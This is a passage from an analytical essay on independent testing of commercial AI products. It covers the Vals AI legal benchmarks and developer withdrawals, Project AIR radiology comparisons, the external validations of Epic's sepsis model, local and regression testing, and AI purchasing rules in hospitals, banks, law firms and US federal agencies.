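Keeping test questions secret stops developers from tuning a product to them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Only 27 of the 927 questions in Finance Agent v2 are public, while the published scores are based on 450. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, about 13 of the scored questions would be faulty, but there would be a 44% chance that the 27 public questions contained no errors.

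The questions aren't completely secret, either, because testing a model through its developer's API means sending them to the developer's computers. Li and colleagues say Vals AI limits the number of runs to guard against contamination and gaming, but after the first run the protection also depends on the developer not keeping or using the questions.

An assurance body can allow more scrutiny without revealing questions still in use. It could let outside experts inspect a random sample of the scored questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish how many reference answers they disputed. It could also release tests once it retires them. Vals AI no longer runs CorpFin on new models, so keeping its 858 scored questions secret now protects very little. If the company published them, credit lawyers could check whether the models had stalled at 73% because of their own mistakes or errors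 in the answer key.

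## Agreeing who may withdraw and what is published

Even with a sound answer key, a tester's report can mislead buyers if developers can keep their poor scores out of it. The terms that the tester and the developers agree before testing starts determine whether developers can do this.

### The terms of a testing agreement

Developers take part voluntarily in Vals AI's legal studies, but the Stanford study tested Lexis+ AI apparently without the developer's consent. Testing becomes compulsory only when someone with power over the developer, such as the regulator in Gujarat or a very large buyer, insists on it.

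A developer that agrees to a test may still have the right to withdraw. If it must decide before seeing its scores, it can withdraw because the tester set up the product badly or because a new version is about to come out, but not because it scored poorly. If it can decide afterwards, it can withdraw for any of these reasons, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one it was.

A right of reply gives the developer less power than a right to withdraw. The tester might send each developer its own results and some of its failed answers two weeks before publication. If the developer shows that a question named the wrong jurisdiction or that the tester used the wrong setting, the tester corrects the mistake. If they still disagree, the tester publishes the score unchanged, with the developer's objection next to it.

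The agreement should also settle who owns the report. A developer that commissions a private test and owns the result can withhold a bad report, or quote only the good line from a mixed one. The tester can prevent selective quotation by requiring any quotation to link to the full report. To stop a developer from withholding a report, the tester would have to keep the right to publish it, which many customers would probably refuse.

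### Who left the Vals legal reports

Before it had any results to publish, Vals AI named five participating companies, listed in LegalTechTalk's *Vals AI, the LLM evaluator, Announces a Market-First Legal AI Benchmarking Study* as Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Harvey, vLex and Vecflow. Each company chose its tasks and could withdraw from any of them, or from the whole study, until publication. Harvey withdrew from the task on searching company filings, and vLex from the one on chronologies. Vals AI lists both withdrawals but doesn't give the reasons or say how far testing had got.

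LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks (data extraction, summaries and questions about documents) after Vals AI had written the report. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, the company said the timing had not worked because it had released a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI, which made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

This may well be true, and a law firm reading the report would have been deciding whether to buy the upgraded product. But any study that takes months has this problem, and Thomson Reuters stayed in the study with a version of CoCounsel released the previous August. LexisNexis could have let its scores stand with a note about the upgrade and asked for a retest. Neither its statement nor Vals AI's account of the withdrawal makes clear whether the company had seen its scores, so outsiders can't tell how much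 the scores influenced the decision.

The withdrawals also changed the impression that the remaining results gave. Vals AI wrote that all the AI tools beat the lawyers at summarising documents, which was true of the four tools in the report, but it had tested five. After Harvey left the filings task, Vecflow's Oliver was the only AI tool in it, so Vals AI could call Oliver the best-performing AI tool even though it scored 15 points below the lawyers. Vals AI wrote in the executive summary that Harvey opted into six of the seven tasks, and did not mention until the section on participants that Harvey had also entered the seventh and then left.

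Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* shows that in February 2025 Vals AI's partner in the study expected the coming report on legal research to cover the same four companies plus LexisNexis. None of the five appeared in that report, which came out in October. Vals AI wrote that the developers that had originally opted into legal research "chose not to be included", but did not name them.

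A vLex spokesperson told LawSites that the company had dropped out because the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason for not opting in. Legal IT Insider noted that legal research had become relevant to Harvey only in June, when it integrated its product with LexisNexis. Vals AI collected the answers in July, so Harvey may have had little to test. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one "big player" took part and then kept its results private, but did not name the company. It could have been vLex.

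### The case for letting developers leave

Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that getting everyone to take part in the first study had been like a major "diplomatic mission". A developer that enters a public ranking risks a bad score that competitors will quote to customers long after it has fixed the product, and the score may be the tester's fault. Well-known companies have the most to lose. As Artificial Lawyer pointed out, their executives don't want the public to hear that they came behind a smaller rival, even by 1%. A right to withdraw makes taking part much less risky.

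An invented example shows the disadvantage. Suppose eight products score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 85, with a mean of 67.5. If the developers of the lowest four withdraw, the published mean rises to 77.5, although no product has improved. If lawyers scored 68 on the same test, the tester could truthfully report that every AI product in the ranking beat them, even though half of the products tested did not. The product that scored 70 also drops from fourth out of eight to last out of four, which gives its developer a reason to withdraw too, and that would put the product that scored 75 in last place.

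Refusing to let anyone withdraw could still leave buyers with less information. Suppose that only the developers of the top three products, confident of doing well, would enter under a binding agreement. The report would then show a mean of 80 and omit the product that scored 70, which buyers would have seen under the more lenient terms. A tester has to guess how many developers a stricter agreement would deter. In 2024, with no earlier study to point to, Vals AI had good reason to fear that it would lose most of them. The legal research study weakens this case for allowing withdrawal, because the market leaders did not take part even though they could have withdrawn.

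One compromise is to remove a withdrawn product's name but keep its score in the totals. In the example, the tester would name four products and report a mean of 67.5 for all eight. This doesn't work when only one developer leaves, as LexisNexis did, because anyone could calculate its score from the other four scores and the overall mean. If two leave, each can work out the other's score. An established tester could instead let developers withdraw until it sends out the scores, and after that only let them reply. This would protect a developer from a test that had gone wrong, if the tester let it check the setup first.

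### When silence is bad news

Economists have an argument that withdrawal should not matter much. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if sellers can prove their quality, buyers should treat silence as bad news, which pushes nearly all sellers to disclose.

Suppose the eight developers each know their own score and none has published it. Buyers assume that any given product scores about 67.5, so the developers with 70 or more gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the other four products average 57.5, so the developers with 60 and 65 publish too. The last two products average 52.5, so the developer with 55 also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the remaining product scored 50.

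This works only under several conditions, most of which are not met in legal AI. Buyers have to know that a silent developer has a score, but a law firm reading the October 2025 report couldn't tell which of the absent companies had taken the test. A developer that declined before testing began may not have known how it would do, so its absence is much weaker evidence about its product than a withdrawal after seeing the scores would be.

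Buyers and developers also have to agree that the score measures something worth knowing. LexisNexis said its results were out of date, and vLex said the test did not suit its kind of product. Either objection could be sincere or an excuse, and as long as buyers can't tell which, a developer loses little by keeping its results unpublished.

Finally, buyers have to be willing to act on their suspicions. A law firm whose lawyers have used Westlaw for twenty years is unlikely to cancel it because Thomson Reuters missed one study. A large developer can also point buyers to results from a different evaluation. In August 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) described how experienced attorneys had reviewed Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. The review may be careful, but buyers can't use it to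 compare CoCounsel with Alexi.

### Project AIR

A Dutch research group has compared medical products by name, leaving fewer gaps in the record. Its Project AIR tests AI software for radiology that is already on sale in Europe. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues reported the project's first results in January 2024 in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*. They tested nine of the 17 eligible products on X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals.

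Seven of the products look for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The researchers measured the chance that a product rates a random X-ray with a nodule as more suspicious than a random one without. The human readers averaged 0.81, and four products did better, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, according to Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR*. The study found no evidence that the other three differed from the readers. Two more products estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Their typical errors were 0.63 and 0.57 years, not clearly different from the readers' 0.68.

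Because the researchers gave the number of eligible products, readers can estimate how much the missing ones might matter. Four of the seven nodule products tested, or 57%, beat the readers in the study. If all eight missing products were nodule detectors, the true share could be anywhere from 27% (four out of 15), if none of them would have beaten the readers, to 80% (12 out of 15), if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but a hospital should not conclude from the 57% that most nodule detectors on the market are better than radiologists.

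At least some large developers will accept an unflattering comparison in public. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* names the nine products tested, and Siemens Healthineers' is among the three nodule detectors that did no better than the readers. The same article also contains the kind of coverage developers fear. It opens by reporting that the two bone age products "fell short", although its own figures show that they did about as well as the experts. A right of reply to the tester would not have protected their developers from such coverage.

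In *Validatie en implementatie van commerciële AI-software in de radiologie*, van Leeuwen (2023), the project's lead author, compares it to the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association. A consumer group can buy a washing machine without telling the manufacturer, but Project AIR has to invite developers to supply their software. She expects developers to have a strong incentive to take part if hospitals and insurers use the results when deciding what to buy or pay for. Developers can also enter again if their product has changed. The researchers keep the test images confidential so that they can reuse them, and in September 2024 *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (Besouw, 2024) invited developers to enter new versions and new products. An objection like LexisNexis's would carry less weight in such a scheme.

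Testers can also name the products without saying which score belongs to which. A team in Sheffield compared seven chest X-ray products on images from 5,235 patients, and RT Medical, a Brazilian imaging company, reports that the results were anonymous. The most sensitive product found 77.8% of the visible cancers and the least sensitive found 20.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*. Radiologists had found 59.7%, according to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*. These percentages are consistent with a total of 72 visible cancers, of which the most sensitive product would have found 56, the radiologists 43 and the least sensitive product 15.

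A hospital that already uses one of the seven would badly want to know which one it has. If the researchers told each developer its own result, the hospital can ask the developer for it. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works much better here, because the hospital knows the developer took the test, and the developer would find it hard to explain a refusal to answer.

### The participation record

Every report should record who was invited, who declined, and who withdrew and at what stage. *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* comes close. Of the nine companies contacted, four took part. The other five either had no suitable product ready or could not agree terms for transferring the data. Readers can see that the absences had ordinary causes, but not which reason applied to which company.

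For the invented test of eight products, the tester might record that it invited twelve companies, of which two did not reply, two declined before testing, and four withdrew after seeing their scores. It would name all eight absent companies and give any reasons in their own words. Developers would have to agree to this when they sign up, since a company that has just seen a poor score is unlikely to consent. The tester should also repeat the number of withdrawals beside each ranking, because buyers will often see the ranking in an advertisement or news story without the rest of the report.

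## Repeating the test at the buyer's site and after updates

Even a complete and honest report describes only how a product did on the tester's cases, with the tester's settings, at the time of the test. A buyer may get different results. Its cases may be harder, or its records may be in another form, such as scanned rather than typed contracts. Its staff may ignore warnings that the tester's markers read carefully. The condition the product looks for may also be rarer at the buyer's site, which makes each alarm less reliable even if the product works just as well.

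### What a lower rate of disease does to an alarm

Researchers tested a widely used sepsis alert at a health system where about 7% of patients had sepsis. The alert flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 17% of the others (a specificity of 83%). The table compares this health system with an invented hospital where the alert has the same sensitivity and specificity but 2% of patients have sepsis.

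| Per 1,000 patients | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 23 | 7 |
| False alarms | 158 | 167 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 4% |

Staff at the second hospital get almost as many alarms as staff at the first, but they have to check about 26 patients to find one case, compared with 8 at the first, so some will probably stop checking.

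A buyer can do this calculation using the published sensitivity and specificity, along with the rate of the condition at its own site. The result is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The alert in the example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, which Project AIR also used for lung nodules, is here the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

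In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. (The table has 13% because it rounds the sepsis rate up from 6.6%.)

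Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, so the model could get credit for predicting what a doctor had already noticed. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. When another Michigan team later used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, close to chance, HealthITAnalytics reports.

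Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning each hospital should do first. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The point about the threshold is weak. A higher one would have cut false alarms but missed more than 67% of sepsis cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, because they had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of them, which some hospitals might accept.

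The model also seems to have helped at least one hospital. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that, in a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so a new buyer could not have relied on any one of those figures to predict how the model would perform at its own site.

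#### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. It had started work on the update in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

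| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that finds 60% of cases | Alerts that are right | Septic patients without a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

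The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. But each hospital would still have needed its own test to use the model well. Emory's threshold of 37 would have missed more than 40% of sepsis cases at Michigan. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

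The last column of the table depends on how quickly a hospital's laboratory works. During a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to produce a reliable score. The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a result came back. At Michigan these were 30% of septic patients, so a model that found 60% of the others found only about 42% of all cases.

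The AUC was lower at the two large referral centres. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts in hospital than when patients arrive with it. A community hospital could therefore get better results than Michigan did. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

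### Should local tests replace external ones?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a model before using it and then keep repeating the test. Testers often choose outside datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models rely on data about how a hospital works as well as on patients' biology, so Youssef and colleagues would wonder how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues similarly argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

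Under the proposal, a hospital first runs the model on past records, then in silent mode, in which the model scores current patients but no clinician sees the scores. The hospital compares the scores with what happened to the patients, tunes the model and switches it on. Later the hospital repeats the test, in case its patients or routines have changed.

This is a convincing case for adding local tests, but a less convincing one for dropping external tests. A hospital choosing among nine nodule detectors can't run nine silent trials, but an external comparison could cut the list to two. Local tests are also less independent, because the staff who run them may have chosen the product. And if hospitals don't publish their results, other buyers learn nothing from them. The 2021 study used Michigan's own patients, and its published results were also a warning to other hospitals.

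#### What small hospitals can afford

The main practical objection is that small hospitals lack the money, staff and patients to repeat the test. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a study of infections after surgery, found that updating a model with local data improved it at two academic hospitals, but the updating also took many patient records and labour-intensive preparation.

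More money would not give a small hospital enough patients for the test. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 2% has about 20 sepsis cases a year. If a model finds 12 of 20, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. After a year of collecting data, the hospital still could not tell whether the model finds 40% of cases or 80%.

It could learn about false alarms much sooner. At the rates in the first example, the model would raise about 43 alarms in three months, of which perhaps 2 would be right. If the developer had promised that one alarm in five would be right, three months in silent mode would be enough to reject that promise, because the chance of so few correct alarms would be less than 1% if it were true.

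Small hospitals could also pool their results. In the 2026 study, each health system analysed its own data and no patient data left the site. Twenty small hospitals that did the same would have 400 cases between them, which would cut the margin of error to about 5 points. The model could still fail at one hospital, perhaps because its laboratory is slow, and the pooled figure might not show it.

Many American hospitals say they already test their AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 58% monitored all or most of them after introducing them. But hospitals were describing their own work, and the percentages don't measure how well they did it, since an evaluation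 might be a year in silent mode or a few hours with a spreadsheet. The figures therefore don't necessarily contradict Califf's remark that no American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use.

Local testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in a larger system, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Until recently, the hospitals least able to test often didn't use AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a system.

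Generative AI is weakening that protection. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. After adjusting for other differences, they found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were about as likely as others to have adopted it. These hospitals now also have AI-written notes and summaries to check.

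### When results go out of date

The answers in Vals AI's October 2025 report on legal research were already three months old when it was published. A law firm relying on the report a year later would be choosing between products as they were fifteen months earlier, and couldn't assume that they had all improved equally since.

Medical results can lag much further behind. The multicentre validation of Epic's revised model appeared three and a half years after the model's release. Hospitals also update at different times. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, so the 2021 results were still relevant to them.

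A model can also get worse without an update. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which the predictive value of Epic's model dropped significantly over time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC rose and fell between 0.66 and 0.74 during 19 weeks of use. A hospital that tested the tool only in a good period would have overestimated its performance in other weeks.

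Some changes call for a new test straight away:

| Change | Example of what could go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | A new language model follows the old instructions differently | All the repeat cases, and new ones if many answers change |
| Prompts or settings | An instruction to write shorter summaries leads the software to omit allergies | Cases that depend on the changed instruction, and a sample of the rest |
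| Data sources | A new laboratory system renames the blood count, and the model no longer receives it | Whether each input arrives, then the repeat cases |
| User group | Trainees accept answers that senior lawyers would question | A trial with the new users |
| Mix of cases | A hospital opens a cancer unit, where sepsis may be harder to predict | Cases from the new unit |

Rerunning old cases would not help with the last two changes, because the software would give the same answers as before.

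### Detecting a change with a small set of cases

A buyer can keep a fixed set of cases with marked answers and run it after every update. Software engineers call this a regression test. By the rule of three, if an update breaks 5% of a product's answers, 60 random cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one broken answer. If it breaks only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, so the buyer should also add some rare cases where a mistake would be dangerous.

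Using the same cases each time also makes a small change easier to detect. Suppose a contract-review tool gets 88 of 100 cases right before an update and 81 after it. If the two tests used different cases, the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points, and a drop of 7 could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both tests used the same cases, and 7 answers went from right to wrong while none improved. If the update had made no overall difference, each changed answer would have been as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance of all seven changing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁷, or about 1.6%.

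Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the buyer should first run the test set twice on the unchanged product to see how many answers vary. The buyer also has to keep the test cases out of any data used for tuning.

A bad result is useful only if the buyer can act on it. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends a documented plan for returning to the previous version. The buyer may not have that option if the product runs on the developer's computers. It also may not know when such a product is updated, so it should also run the test set on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

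### Monitoring after deployment

Before purchase, a tester can compare a product's output with known answers, and nobody acts on that output. Once the product is in use, staff act on its output, and the correct answer may not be known until weeks later, if ever.

Those responses can distort the measurements. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 study required a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as septic, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version went live. Conversely, if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

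A hospital replacing one model with another can avoid some of this by running the new one silently while staff continue to use the old one. To find out whether a tool helps patients, the hospital needs to compare patients treated with and without it. Angus and colleagues point out that most existing standards for health AI don't require this comparison, because the standards focus on safety and on following procedures. This gap matters more now that the Coalition for Health AI has turned from central laboratories towards monitoring.

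Monitoring works best as an early warning. Without waiting for diagnoses, a hospital can track alerts, missing inputs and the share of alerts that staff dismiss. If the share of patients with an alert jumps from 18% to 30% in a week, the hospital can run its fixed set of cases. If the scores on those cases have changed, the software has changed too, and the hospital should contact the developer. If they haven't, the cause is probably in the patients or the incoming data, and the hospital needs to test the model on recent cases.

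## Writing independent validation into purchasing rules

A hospital that finds an update has made its software worse can do little unless its contract lets it stop paying, return to the old version or cancel. Buyers can best negotiate these terms before signing, while the developer still wants the sale, and can also ask then for evidence that the product works. Some purchasing rules require tests by someone other than the developer, some let the buyer rely on the developer's own claims, and some cover only how the buyer manages its AI.

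### Health care

Most American health systems that buy AI evaluate it in some way. In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine, at the hospital group UPMC, and the research firm KLAS interviewed 27 health care leaders. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% had deployed products from outside developers, and 92% of those had evaluated them, which works out at 23 of 25 organisations. Only 44% (12 of 27) had a dedicated testing environment.

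Some of the leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a product suited the staff's workflow, and others used it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and safety over time. Most tested products with analytics tools that came with their record system or that the developer supplied. They judged a product's value most often by efficiency and productivity, and less often by financial return and clinical outcomes. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that it had validated a note-taking product when it had found only that doctors finished their notes sooner.

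The best-known outside check on hospitals does not fill this gap. In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certificate covering governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and staff training and transparency. Surveyors can ask whether a hospital has a process for checking the AI products it uses, but they do not check the products.

Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, became the first certified system in late July. BENZAIT, a consultant that helped it prepare, told Biz New Orleans that the certification took three weeks, although the framework behind it had been in use for four years. Before a purchase, each tool needs an executive sponsor, a case for its value and a weighted risk assessment across 12 areas. The assessment may draw on a test of the product, but BENZAIT describes no requirement for one.

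The same health system shows that a large buyer can get difficult terms if it insists. Its chief digital officer says in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* that its contracts bar developers from using patients' data for their own benefit unless they can show that doing so would improve patients' care. A buyer with that much bargaining power could probably also get a term on accuracy.

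URAC's accreditation also examines how organisations manage AI. URAC announced that eight organisations had earned it by September 2026, in fields such as pharmacy, virtual mental health care and medical review. In the announcement, URAC describes a growing demand for "independent validation of how artificial intelligence is developed and used", which a hurried buyer could easily take to mean that URAC had tested the products.

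Governments could give such programmes much more weight. URAC's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that more than 20 US states had asked about the accreditation, some because they were considering legislation or using it in their own departments. The Affordable Care Act offers a precedent, since it requires health plans on its insurance exchanges to be accredited. A similar rule for AI would quickly create a market for governance reviews, but not for product tests.

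### Banks

Banks have the longest experience of checking the models they buy. In 2011, US regulators told them to have their models, including purchased ones, reviewed by people who had not built them. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge" as its central idea, meaning critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find a problem, enough independence to report it and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. For a purchased model, either the bank's own staff or an outside party can do this analysis, normally before the bank first uses the model.

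Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates how likely borrowers are to default. Reviewers first examine the model's design and assumptions. If the developer keeps the code and data secret, the reviewers can compare the model's estimates with another model's. Later they compare the estimates with the actual defaults. If the model gave 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default each, the bank should have expected about 100 defaults, give or take 10. If 150 borrowers default, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, unless something like a recession hit many of them at once. The bank then keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or the market change.

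The bank can make the comparison without the developer's help because the loans are its own and it eventually learns whether each one is repaid. This is much harder with a language model that summarises credit agreements, since no later event shows whether a summary was right.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also weaker than the word "duty" suggests. The agencies aim it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks they need not validate their models every year.

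Regulators have begun to address this gap by questioning banks instead of writing rules. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes federal regulators asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut one down.

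The OCC followed in November with a framework for examiners who review generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that it creates no new requirements for banks but raises the question of who is responsible under the contract when a purchased model's error harms a customer. Banks will want to have an answer for examiners, so the framework's questions may well change contracts. Most of them concern control and security, though, so a bank could answer them all well without knowing how often its contract-reading software misses a clause.

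### Law firms

Law firms largely choose their own questions, sometimes with a developer's help. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* suggests asking where the developer stores client data, who can see it, whether the developer will train its AI on it, who owns the output, and what legal content and expertise the product draws on. A firm should ask all these questions, but the answers would not show how often the product is wrong.

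Thomson Reuters recommends independent benchmarks and cites the results of its product CoCounsel in Vals AI's first legal report. It claims that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of four tasks. Vals AI's figures contradict this for chronologies and data extraction, where no AI tool led by more than 4 points. CoCounsel did lead by more than 10 points on the average of the four tasks, with 79.5% to the lawyers' 67.9%, so the claim may be a careless summary of a real result. But a firm that relied on it would have been wrong about two of the four tasks, which is a good reason to ask for the tester's full report rather than the developer's summary.

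Corporate clients could ask for more, since they bear the consequences of a missed clause. In Factor's survey, only about a fifth of legal leaders had high trust in AI's outputs, but developers can't easily respond to general distrust. If clients required their law firms to name the AI tools they use and produce a test report for each, developers would have something specific to supply.

### US federal agencies

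*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the strictest testing requirements of these rules. It binds US government agencies and covers contracts they have put out to tender since the end of September 2025. The OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) listed it as US purchasing guidance in July 2026.

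An agency must test proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the product, for example every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble the cases the product will handle in use, and the developer should not be able to see it. The developer must give the agency the access and time it needs. This is close to external validation, except that the buyer does the testing instead of an outside body.

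The memo also lets an agency rely on tests run by the developer, as long as the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The memo exempts common commercial products with some AI inside, such as word processors. It bars contracts from stopping an agency from sharing test results internally, but it does not give the agency a right to publish them. If the Department of Veterans Affairs tested a note-taking product thoroughly, a private hospital considering the same product might never see the results.

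Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions about people's health, credit or access to public services. These rules require testing before deployment and an impact assessment, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. An agency must pause or stop using a system that does not comply, and must publish any waiver and the reasons for it, according to the National Law Review.

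The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, takes a softer approach in its clause for language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor can therefore comply even if its model is often wrong, as long as it made reasonable efforts.

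The government has stronger powers after the purchase. It may run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety and bias, and may suspend use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes the model's performance or truthfulness materially worse. A contractor that never checks its model's accuracy will rarely find a decline to report, so the buyer should specify the required measurements as well as the notice period.

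The clause also requires contractors to vet subcontractors that handle government data, but Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that they can rely on the subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit or certification material. That may be reasonable for data security, where established audits exist, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model summarises a medical file correctly.

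### A clause for a note-taking product

A buyer can combine the best parts of these rules by taking hidden test cases from the OMB memo, prompt notice and the right to suspend use from GSA, and reviewers with real authority from the bank rules. The table shows what a hospital's agreement to buy an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, might contain. The numbers are illustrative.

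| Part | Question it settles | Wording for an ambient scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What does the developer promise? | Fewer than 1 draft note in 100 contains a serious mistake, meaning a false statement or an omission that two physicians separately judge could cause serious harm. |
| Cases | What will the tester use? | 630 consultations with 630 different patients, drawn at random from four named clinics over one month. The hospital obtains the patients' consent and does not tell the developer which consultations it has drawn. |
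| Version | Which product does the result describe? | The release, language model and settings in use on the first day. The developer changes none of them during the test. |
| Threshold | What counts as a pass? | No more than 2 of the 630 notes contain a serious mistake before a doctor edits them. |
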